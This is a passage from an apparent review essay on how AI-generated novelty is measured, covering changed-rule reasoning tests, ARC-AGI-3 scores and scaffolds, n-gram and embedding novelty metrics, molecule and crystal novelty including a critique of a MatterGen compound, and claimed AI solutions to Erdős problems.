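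On transformative problems, accuracy often stayed at 0% after training. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model was still using the old method, which worked on the simpler variants. On transformative problems about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% before training to 40% after, evidently because rewarding the familiar method had made the model use a better one less often.

Calling this "transformative" is generous, because counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard textbook technique. The problems are new relative to the 1,000 training examples, and success would have shown that the model could choose a suitable known method when its recent training had favored a different one. It would not have shown transformation in Boden's sense, which requires a change in the rules of a field.

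Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, without further training. Accuracy started high and fell to near zero as problems became more complex. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix problems, actual calculation made up about 65% of the reasoning at the lowest complexity level and under 40% at the seventh, with guesses replacing much of the missing calculation. The calculations it performed were more often correct at the higher levels. So these failures came at least partly from the model not carrying out a method it was able to execute.

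### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Another way to separate recall from rule-following is to change one rule of a well-known task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) did this with two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 10, 27 + 35 = 62. In base 8, the answer is 64, because 7 + 5 makes one eight, which carries as a 1, with 4 left over. The steps are the same in both bases, but a model that had mainly memorised base-10 sums would tend to answer 62.

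The design controls for two other explanations. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16 but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11, so comparing them shows how much familiarity matters. The researchers also checked whether each model could give the next number when counting in the given base. A model that answers that 18 comes after 17 in base 8 has misunderstood the question, so its wrong sums are weak evidence about its ability to add.

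*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) applied the same idea to models trained with rewards. Some problems changed the order of operations so that addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division. Under that rule 2 + 3 × 4 is 20, but the model calculated in the usual order, which would give 14. Across all the changed-rule problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary ones, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.0%, compared with 64.2%.

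The study describes this as recitation taking priority over reasoning. A drop of that size shows that the models have a strong tendency to apply the familiar rule. But the larger model still got two in five changed problems right, which is hard to explain if it only recited. Both models are also far smaller than the ones now producing new mathematics.

### Learning games without instructions

Changed-rule tests state the new rule in the prompt, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, requires the player to discover the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers tried to make each game new. The games use only coloured cells on a 64-by-64 grid, with no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. The designers judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

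The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and built them to differ from the 25 public ones, because the public and private puzzles in the two earlier versions of the test were much alike. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for the colours in those earlier puzzles although the prompt never mentioned it, which strongly suggests that such puzzles were in its training data.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it without help before the designers would include it. A player's score on a level depends on how many actions it used, *a*, compared with a human baseline, *h*:

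$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap for players who beat the baseline. Someone who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and the test stops a model that has used five times the typical human number of actions.

At launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The leading models must have failed almost everything, because even under the strict formula, a model that finished every level just before the cut-off would have scored about 4%.

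ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two slightly later models to find out why. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth action that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should combine the two to copy the pattern in the corner. Both models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. This resembles the failure with the changed order of operations, where the model followed a familiar pattern instead of the one it was given.

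Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The next level depended on the click's actual effect, and the model never recovered.

Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
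|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 100% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

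### What the gap between setups means

The two setups run the same model on the same games but use different scaffolds (the prompts, tools and control code around the model). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard scaffold of July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but in long games the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI's scaffold keeps the reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

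The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its approach by arguing that a common setup without any provider's special settings makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard and adapted setups. For GPT-6 Astra, the setup mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort.

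The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the scaffold's role ("harness" means scaffold, and AGI is artificial general intelligence). The adapted scaffold preserves what the model has worked out and contains no hints about the games. If memory alone were enough, GPT-5.6 Sol should also have come close to 100% with this scaffold, but it reached only 38.3% on the easier public games. Even in the standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September.

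When people design a scaffold around particular games, they supply part of the solution, so a high score is weaker evidence of the model's own ability. The foundation hired researchers to build such scaffolds using three public games, then tested them on the rest. With a scaffold, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

The adapted score is more relevant to whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, because people also remember their own reasoning between moves. The standard score is better for comparing developers, or for measuring how well a model does when it can keep only its notes. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

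The games may have been less new by then, because the format and 25 examples had been public for about half a year, and a developer could in principle generate many similar games and train on them. ARC Prize tries to discount such preparation but can't rule it out. Each private game was still new, even if the model had seen others like it.

### From failing a test to being unable to discover

A model can do badly on tasks built to differ from its training data and still make discoveries. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can finish in minutes, but it also solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This long-standing problem asks whether every network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. The solution is a counterexample to an argument people often make from failures like these, that models can't make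 discoveries because they fail away from their training data and a discovery by definition lies away from that data.

The argument wrongly treats distance from the training data as a single quantity. The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives a better explanation, which is that reasoning models do well where they have broad knowledge of a field and exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. They have both in mathematics, but in a game without instructions they have little relevant knowledge and only sparse signs of progress, so a model can be strong at mathematics and still do very badly at the game. The failures still matter under this explanation, because they suggest that success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where models know little or answers are slow to check.

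Forecasts based on such failures have also held up poorly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, took scores below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, as evidence that broad knowledge and flexible reasoning are separate challenges. It also suggested that leading models' weak results on interactive tasks pointed to fundamental gaps in how they explore. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on the interactive games. The separation between knowledge and reasoning may have been real for the models of the time, but it wasn't a lasting property of language models.

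Success on these tests also doesn't establish an ability to make discoveries. Every game has a solution that its designers knew and that at least two untrained people found, so a model that solves one hasn't produced anything new to people in any interesting sense. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games' rules, something he had long argued AI systems would need. He thinks the key unknown is how robust that ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

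## How is an output compared with the training data?

To check whether a model's poem or crystal is new, researchers search the training data for the closest match and decide how similar the two can be before the output no longer counts as new. The simplest method is to look for identical runs of words in text, or identical structures in chemistry. Both methods miss near-copies, so researchers have also tried comparing meanings, plots and fragments of molecules.

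### Counting runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The n-gram novelty of a text Q, relative to a corpus C, is the share of its n-grams that never occur in the corpus:

$$\text{novelty}_n(Q) = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } Q \text{ that do not occur in } C}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } Q}.$$

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) gives a small example that uses letters as tokens. The corpus has two documents, "hello" and "world", and the output is "lloyd". Only one of the output's five letters, y, is new, so its novelty for n = 1 is 1/5. Two of its four pairs, oy and yd, are new, so its novelty for n = 2 is 2/4. For n = 3 it is 2/3, because only "llo" occurs in the corpus, and for n = 4 it is 2/2, because both runs of four letters are new.

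In any text, the percentage of n-word sequences that don't appear in the training data rises with n. Almost every pair of words occurs somewhere in a large corpus, but a run of fifty words almost never does unless someone copied it. The percentage therefore means little without the value of n and some human writing to compare it with.

McCoy and colleagues made this comparison in 2021 for small models trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Merrill and colleagues report that those models' short n-grams were less novel than those in human text, and their long ones more novel. They repeated the test on Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's public training corpus, the Pile, is about thirty times larger than the earlier models' corpus. Each model wrote 500 documents of 1,000 tokens.

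Finding fair human text took some care. The obvious choice was the part of the Pile that its makers had held back from training, but a quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% appeared there in full. The team used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cutoff date instead. The shares of new n-grams were:

| Text | 2-grams | 10-grams | 100-grams |
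|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 8% | 93% | 99% |
| Later human writing | 5% | 98% | 100% |

This is the opposite of the 2021 result. The larger model produced slightly more new combinations of neighbouring words than people did, but it repeated long passages more often. Many of those passages were software licences and standard opening lines of code. One 64-token passage from a licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. People copy such text too, but it seldom appears in Reddit posts and scientific papers, so part of the gap probably reflects the kind of document the model generated.

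Larger Pythia models copied more. The longest training-data match ending at a given token averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest model and 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for the later human writing. Lowering the temperature, which let the chess models outplay the people in their data by removing errors, also increased copying. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of the largest model's 10-grams were new.

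### Searching trillions of tokens

To find a phrase without rereading the whole corpus, a program needs an index. One kind, the suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore listed together, like the words beginning with "con" in a dictionary. The program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. With 4.2 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched corpora of 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens with infini-gram, a tool that uses suffix arrays.

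Merrill and colleagues built a different index, a network of states connected by arrows. A program follows the arrows one token at a time and records the length of the longest run ending at the current token that also occurs in the corpus. If each letter is a token and the corpus contains "llo" and "d" but not "y", the lengths for "lloyd" are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. The time per token doesn't grow with the size of the corpus, but the index takes 29 bytes per corpus token, while a suffix array takes 7. The index for the 334 billion tokens of the Pile takes almost 10 terabytes, and the team built it in 30 pieces on separate machines.

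### What expert writers thought of new phrases

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether n-gram novelty identifies creative writing. They paid 26 professional writers to read short passages closely and rate individual expressions, and collected 8,618 ratings. Half of the passages in the main set came from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and the other half from OLMo and OLMo-2, two models with public training data. An expression counted as creative if a writer judged that it made sense on its own, fitted its context and was original.

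Its measure of novelty is a refinement of simple counting. For each word, the program takes the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus and calculates

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{context followed by word})}{\text{count}(\text{context})}.$$

Suppose "like a frozen" occurs 10,000 times in a corpus, followed by "lake" 2,000 times and by "gesture" twice. Then "lake" has a probability of 0.2 and "gesture" has a probability of 0.0002. An expression is scored by its perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of its words' probabilities, so rare continuations raise the score.

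An increase of one standard deviation in the novelty score nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative, which would raise a 7% chance to about 13%. About 91% of expressions in the top quarter for novelty did not count as creative, but most of that quarter would have been uncreative even with a perfect measure, because only about 7% of the ratings marked an expression as original.

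The errors in the other direction are better evidence against the measure. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty scores. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", in which every word is ordinary. A writer admired it because it conveyed the narrator's emotional distance from his partner, an effect that depends on the rest of the story. By contrast, Claude 4.1 described tape held between someone's fingers "like a frozen gesture", a rare phrase that didn't work in its context.

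In the human passages, novelty had no measurable effect on whether an expression fitted its context. In OLMo-2's passages, each standard-deviation increase in novelty cut the odds of a good fit by nearly 40%. This is probably because a writer and an editor chose to keep the unusual phrases in published fiction, whereas many of the model's unusual phrases are mistakes. If so, n-gram novelty measures different things in human and model text, and comparing their novelty percentages is less informative than it looks.

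### Putting quality into the score

The harmonic mean that Padmakumar and colleagues use to combine originality and quality is one response to this problem. For a share *o* of unseen n-grams and a quality rating *q*, it equals

$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,o\,q}{o + q}.$$

A text with originality 0.8 and quality 0.2 gets 0.32, and one with 0.5 for both gets 0.5.

The researchers applied the measure to story endings, lines of poetry and unusual uses of household objects. An enlarged version of the study, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that some base models scored lower than human text from the internet. Larger models scored higher, mainly because their output was higher in quality. The first version had already shown this for stories, where going from one to seven billion parameters raised quality from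 0.61 to 0.77 but left the share of new 5-grams at about 37%. These results are compatible with the finding that larger models copy more, because a gain in quality can outweigh a small loss of originality.

Further training after pretraining also raised the score. In the first version, the share of new 5-grams in lines of poetry rose from 41% to 71%, and quality rose from 0.39 to 0.62. Better prompts helped much less. Asking for novelty, or showing the model unusually novel examples, often increased originality but lowered quality.

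These numbers depend heavily on the choice of n. In the same stories by the same model, 17% of 4-grams were new, 42% of 5-grams and 68% of 6-grams. The team settled on this range because nearly all shorter runs are familiar and nearly all longer ones are new, but there is no reason specific to creativity for choosing five words over six.

An n-gram comparison can also miss that a model has retold a well-known story in new words, whatever the value of n. Most of the retelling's n-grams may be new, and a judge may rate it highly. If it scored 0.9 for both novelty and quality, its combined score would also be 0.9.

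### Comparing meaning

To catch a paraphrase, a program has to compare what two texts are about. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, a vector, and training arranges these vectors so that passages with similar meanings point in similar directions. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output *y* as its distance from the nearest passage *d* in the training corpus:

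$$\text{novelty}(y) = \min_{d \in C}\bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr).$$

Here φ is the embedding model, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an output has the vector (3, 4) and the corpus holds two passages, with vectors (5, 0) and (4, 3). The cosines are 15/25 = 0.6 and 24/25 = 0.96. Subtracting these from 1 gives distances of 0.4 and 0.04. The novelty is the distance to the nearest passage, 0.04.

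The search first uses a fast embedding model to find the 100 most similar passages, then a slower model to compare them with the output in more detail. The raw similarities are hard to interpret, partly because the search tools are biased towards short documents. The team therefore divided each one by the median similarity for human text that was not in the corpus. If that median is 0.8 and an output's raw similarity is 0.72, its calibrated similarity is 0.9, so it is slightly less similar to the corpus than typical human writing.

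Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When the models wrote without a prompt, their output resembled the training data more closely than human writing did, even in passages of several hundred tokens. Almost everything at those lengths had appeared new when measured by n-gram counts. When the models continued a human document, SmolLM's output was about as far from the training data as human writing, and SmolLM2's was slightly closer.

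Among correct answers, solutions to school mathematics problems were more similar to the corpus than answers to general questions were. There are few ways to write out a short calculation, so a solution with new numbers still resembles thousands of existing ones. High similarity therefore doesn't prove that a model recalled its answer.

Low similarity can also be misleading. One test question asked what happens if you swallow gum, and the reference answer was that it passes through the digestive system. Before further training, SmolLM2 replied that swallowing gum is not harmful. This answer had a calibrated similarity of 4.88, meaning it was far closer to the corpus than the reference answer was. After further training, the model warned of a blockage, and that answer scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues present both answers as correct and the second as more novel. But the second is at best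 misleading, and it may be so far from the corpus partly because people seldom write it. The team removed answers that its automatic test marked as wrong, so this example suggests that the test missed some errors.

Embeddings also poorly capture the details that many discoveries depend on. Changing one sign in a formula can make a false statement true, but it would probably barely change the embedding of the whole page.

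### One feature at a time

A story can have a stock plot and an unheard-of setting, which a single distance can't express. *GENIE* (2026) replaces the single number with one score per feature. For creative writing, the features include plot, setting, style and narrative perspective. A language model writes questions about each feature, such as "Where does the story take place?", and answers them for the new story and for every story in a comparison group. The feature's score is the average difference between the new answers and the old ones:

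$$G(\text{story}, f) = \frac{1}{|Q_f|}\sum_{q \in Q_f}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\text{difference}(a_{\text{story},q},\, a_{d,q}),$$

where $Q_f$ is the set of questions about feature f, D is the comparison group, and $a_{d,q}$ is the answer that story d gives to question q. Take one question per feature and three comparison stories, two set in villages and one on a space station. A new story about a market on the moon might differ from them by 1, 1 and 2/3, for a setting score of 0.89. If all four stories are about an orphan who finds a map, with small variations, the plot score might be 0.11.

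To test the method, the researchers changed one feature at a time in 100 stories and separately paraphrased the same stories. A good measure of content should change with a new plot but not with a paraphrase. The plot score rose by 0.71 standard deviations after a change of plot, and the feature scores moved by an average of 0.03 after a paraphrase. The Creativity Index, an n-gram measure, rose more for a paraphrase (1.29 standard deviations) than for a new plot (0.93). For embedding distance, the figures were 0.45 for a paraphrase and 0.22 for a new plot, though the researchers considered the change after a paraphrase too small in absolute terms to count as a real difference.

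Of these three measures, only the feature scores both changed clearly when the plot was new and hardly changed when the story was paraphrased. To produce them, another language model rates how different two answers are. Its ratings agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers tested the method only on stories. Some edits also changed other features, since a story told by a different character usually loses part of its plot.

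A bigger limitation here is that *GENIE* compares stories with 3,404 stories by 21 language models, so it measures whether a story differs from what models usually write. A story copied word for word from an obscure novel could score high on every feature.

### Valid, unique and novel molecules

The comparison seems easier in chemistry, because two molecules either have the same structure or they don't. Benchmarks for molecule generators usually report three percentages. Validity is the share of outputs that satisfy the rules of chemical bonding. Uniqueness is the share of valid molecules left after removing duplicates, and novelty is the share of those remaining molecules that are absent from the training set. For example, if 950 of a generator's 1,000 outputs are valid, 760 remain after removing duplicates, and 570 of those are absent from the training set, then validity is 95%, uniqueness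 is 80% and novelty is 75%.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, showed that a molecule can count as new after only a trivial change. Their AddCarbon generator takes a molecule from the training set and adds one carbon atom, which can turn ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, into propanol. According to the summary in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, this program got near-perfect scores on widely used benchmarks. Those benchmarks also check whether the generated molecules have the same overall statistics as real ones, such as the spread of their chemical properties, but one extra carbon atom hardly changes those statistics.

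AddCarbon's molecules really are new to the training data, in the sense that the exact structures don't occur there. What the score lacks is a notion of distance. Chemists often supply one with fingerprints. A common version, which *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* uses, has 1,024 positions, each on or off. A program looks at the surroundings of every atom up to two bonds away and switches on a position for each pattern it finds. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is then

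$$T = \frac{c}{a + b - c},$$

where a and b are the numbers of positions switched on for each molecule and c is the number they share. If a training molecule has 45 positions on, its AddCarbon version has 47, and they share 40, the similarity is 40/52, or about 0.77. A benchmark could reject everything above some threshold, say 0.7, and AddCarbon would lose most of its score.

Any threshold for novelty based on fingerprint distance would be a convention. The distance measures how much of a molecule's structure changed, but even a small change can be important. One extra carbon atom sometimes changes a drug's potency sharply, so a strict threshold would exclude some valuable discoveries along with the trivial variations.

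Simple methods also compete well with generative models for crystals. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compared four generative models with two older methods. One of these, ion exchange, swaps an element in a known compound for a similar one, much as AddCarbon edits a known molecule. Ion exchange was better than the generative models at producing new, stable materials, although many of these materials closely resembled known compounds. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks. Which method is more inventive therefore depends on whether one counts new compounds or new types of structure.

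### The MatterGen compound

MatterGen, a diffusion model from Microsoft, generates crystals by refining a random arrangement of atoms step by step. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) judged its output by the share of structures that are stable, unique and new. A structure is stable if its calculated energy is no more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable known alternative with the same overall composition. It is unique if it matches no other structure the model generated. It is new if it matches none of the roughly 968,000 structures in a reference collection.

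About 75% of the generated structures were stable and 61% were new. Microsoft puts the share that were stable, new and unique at 38.57%. If stability and newness were unrelated, about 46% (0.75 × 0.61) would be both stable and new, so new structures may be less likely to be stable than old ones, provided that these figures are comparable. The share of unique structures fell from 100% among the first 1,000 generated to 52% among ten million, so the uniqueness rates of two generators are comparable only for samples of the same size.

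The reference collection is larger than the training set, which had about 608,000 structures, so "new" in this study is a stricter standard than "absent from the training data" and comes closer to "unknown to people". MatterGen also produced over 2,000 structures that were not in its training set but that researchers had already confirmed in the laboratory. These don't count as new here, but they are good evidence that the model can find real compounds it had not seen.

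As a demonstration, Zeni and colleagues had one generated compound made in a laboratory. It was an oxide with one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, and its measured resistance to compression came within 20% of the target. Juelsholt (2026) argued in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was not new. Chemists had reported a tantalum-chromium oxide with equal amounts of the two metals in 1971, and others worked out its structure a year later. The metals in that structure share the same sites at random, an arrangement called disorder. The published structure of MatterGen's compound, rotated by a quarter turn, has the same atomic positions within measurement error.

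The 1972 structure was in the reference collection, and MatterGen's training data contained at least three ordered versions of the equal-parts compound. They were there because standard energy calculations can't handle randomly occupied sites directly, so people enter an artificial regular arrangement instead. A model trained on such entries can easily propose another regular arrangement of the same disordered material. Zeni and colleagues knew of this risk and had designed their matching program to handle disorder, but the compound still passed as new.

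Juelsholt also reanalysed the published X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had not made the intended compound. The original analysis set the parameters for the atoms' thermal motion to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions of the metals. With realistic values, tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms, which is closer to the known compound's 50% than to the predicted compound's 33%. The known compound is also harder to compress, at 181 gigapascals compared with 169, so the new proportions did not improve the property the researchers had asked for.

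Juelsholt acknowledges that nobody had reported the exact proportions MatterGen proposed. But tantalum and chromium can replace each other in this structure over a continuous range, so anyone could name endless "new" compounds by changing the ratio slightly, much as AddCarbon produces "new" molecules by adding a carbon atom. A new ratio might still count as a discovery if the compound's properties were unusually good, but here they weren't.

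The criticism of this compound is convincing, but it is weak evidence about MatterGen's overall rate of new structures. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among the published predictions, apart from some iron-based oxides that Zeni and colleagues had already flagged as probable versions of disordered materials. The case shows that an automatic comparison with nearly a million structures can miss a match that a crystallographer recognises, and that it did so for the one predicted compound the team chose to synthesise.

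### Choosing the corpus

All these measures need something to compare the output with, and that choice can reverse a result. Lu and colleagues, who introduced the Creativity Index, found that training on human feedback made models' text less original. Padmakumar and colleagues found that further training made it more original. They suggest that the difference may come from the corpus, because Lu and colleagues searched a large collection of internet text while they searched the data on which each model had actually trained. Further training may pull a model's phrasing towards common usage on the web and away from its own sources at the same time. (Their first version compared only one pair of models, so the disagreement may also have other causes.)

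Outsiders can't make the second kind of comparison for most leading models. Saakyan and colleagues therefore built their main study around OLMo and could include GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 only in a small side study, with five passages from each. If researchers can search only part of a model's training data, their figure for n-gram novelty is an upper limit, because searching the rest could only show that some n-grams they counted as new were in the data. If they search a substitute corpus that the model wasn't trained on, the figure may be too high or too low.

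Different novelty scores do not all measure the same thing. Hou and colleagues tested 17 models on eight creativity tasks and found that novelty scores often had weak or negative correlations with other scores. Models that scored well on quality in one field tended to do so in others, but their novelty scores were much less consistent across fields. The researchers attribute this to the tasks defining novelty differently.

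These distances are especially poor measures of novelty in mathematical proofs. A proof of a long-open conjecture may consist largely of standard phrases and notation, and its embedding may lie close to those of many failed attempts. To check whether a theorem is new, someone who can recognise equivalent results in other terminology has to search for earlier versions of it.

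## How can one tell whether people already knew the solution?

The Erdős problems provide the clearest record of how searches for earlier solutions go wrong. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, some famous and many obscure. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. AI companies and amateurs later tried models on the ones marked open, and more than once they announced a first solution to a problem that someone had solved years earlier.

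### Open problems with published solutions

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. As Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* explains, the model had only located solutions already in the literature. Bloom's "open" label meant he personally didn't know of a solution.

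Finding those papers was still useful. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten problems whose published solutions were found this way, and ten more with partial progress. They note that people had wasted effort on problems with known answers. According to Scientific American, AI tools have since helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature.

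The mistake was harder to spot with problem 333 because the model had produced a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted the proof on Christmas morning 2025. He and his friend Liam Price believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely on its own before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

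The problem starts with a set A of whole numbers that gets so sparse that it makes up a vanishing share of all numbers. It asks whether there is always a set B such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B, while the number of members of B up to N becomes negligible compared with √N. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, explain how the negative answer follows from the 1977 paper, which Erdős wrote with D. J. Newman. For almost every choice of n numbers up to N, the paper shows that B needs at least

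$$\min\!\left(\frac{n}{\log N},\ \frac{\sqrt N}{2}\right)$$

members. If N is a trillion and A has 16 million members, the first quantity is about 580,000 and the second is 500,000. B therefore needs at least 500,000 members, which is half of √N, even though A contains only 0.0016% of the numbers. Repeating this at ever larger scales gives an infinite set A for which no suitable B exists.

The 1977 paper predates problem 333 and states its theorem for finite sets, so a search for the problem's wording could easily miss it.

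Barreto and Price had more success with problem 728, which they solved with GPT-5.2 Pro in early January 2026. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof in Lean. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated it back into ordinary mathematics. The core of the result is that

$$\binom{m+k}{k} \ \text{ divides } \ \binom{2m}{m}$$

for infinitely many m, with k growing in proportion to the logarithm of m. (The upper number in each bracket is the size of a collection, and the lower number is how many items one picks from it. The symbol stands for the number of ways to pick them.) For k = 2, the statement holds when m = 5, because 21 divides 252, but fails when m = 4, because 15 doesn't divide 70.

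The proof uses a theorem by Kummer, by which the number of times a prime p divides the right-hand side equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, 5 is 101 in base 2, and adding 101 to itself produces two carries, so 2 divides 252 exactly twice. The proof shows that some m produces enough carries for all the relevant primes at once.

As far as anyone knows, this result is new to people, though most of the method was already known. A forum member searched the literature for an earlier solution, and nobody has reported one. The search did find related work by Carl Pomerance, who had used the same theorem as the new proof, and the same idea that digits behave almost randomly, to study when a single number m + k divides the right-hand side for a fixed k. The new proof lets k grow and handles a more complicated divisor. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that,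 to the best of his and others' knowledge, the result was not in the existing literature, but similar results with similar proofs were. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) later described the problem as open but minor, and within reach of known methods.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that Tao considered the model's solution to problem 281 perhaps the most unambiguous case yet of an AI solving an open problem. An earlier solution then came to light, although Feng and colleagues note that the model's proof is different. A relevant theorem had appeared in print only in a 1966 textbook, which credits it to an unpublished communication, and it seems not to be available online.

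### What happened to 700 open problems

These cases came to light one at a time, mostly after someone had announced a success. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, instead ran an AI system on all 700 problems then marked open on the list. They published the failures too. The system, Aletheia, is built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model and includes a verifier, itself a language model, that reads each proof in ordinary language and rejects those that look wrong. Mathematicians then reviewed the remaining proofs.

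| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Marked open on Bloom's website | 700 |
| Passed the system's own verifier | 212 |
| Passed a quick check by mathematicians | 27 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 4 |

Of the 212 answers that passed the verifier, the mathematicians judged 137 to be fundamentally flawed and 12 to be ambiguous. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of these answered a misread version of the question that was often trivial. Some misreadings came from ambiguous terms and others from errors on the website or in Erdős's papers.

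For five of the 13 remaining problems, Aletheia found an existing published solution. For another four, it worked out a solution and the team later found an earlier one. It was apparently the first to solve two of the other four problems, and apparently the first to answer one part of each of the last two. The team's experts thought that none of these four results would merit a research paper by itself.

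The number of results counted as new was once nine, but it fell as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts. The first public version of the paper listed five new solutions and eight known ones. After publication, Wouter van Doorn, a regular on Bloom's website, noticed that the solution to part of problem 935 used a construction he had posted in November 2025 under a different problem. The revised version lists four new and nine known, as does Quanta Magazine, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still gives five and eight. Each change came from finding earlier work or clarifying the question, not from finding a mathematical error.

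Nine of the 13 answers were therefore already known, a rate that Feng and colleagues consider very unusual for human research. They suggest that the solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. Someone is also more likely to have answered an easy problem in passing, in a remark or as a special case. Selecting the problems that Aletheia could solve probably also selected for those that someone had already solved without noticing.

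### Recall without a source

The team uses the term "subconscious plagiarism" for when a model reproduces something from its training data without crediting the source. This requires no intent, because training on a paper can change the model's parameters enough that the model later reproduces its argument without any sign of where it came from.

Problem 1089 is the most likely example of copying. It concerns how many points in a space of many dimensions are needed to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Aletheia's answer had already appeared in a brief remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering a question from Erdős. Aletheia's reasoning never cited that paper but repeatedly mentioned its sequel, which has an almost identical title and list of authors. Feng and colleagues consider unconscious copying very likely here.

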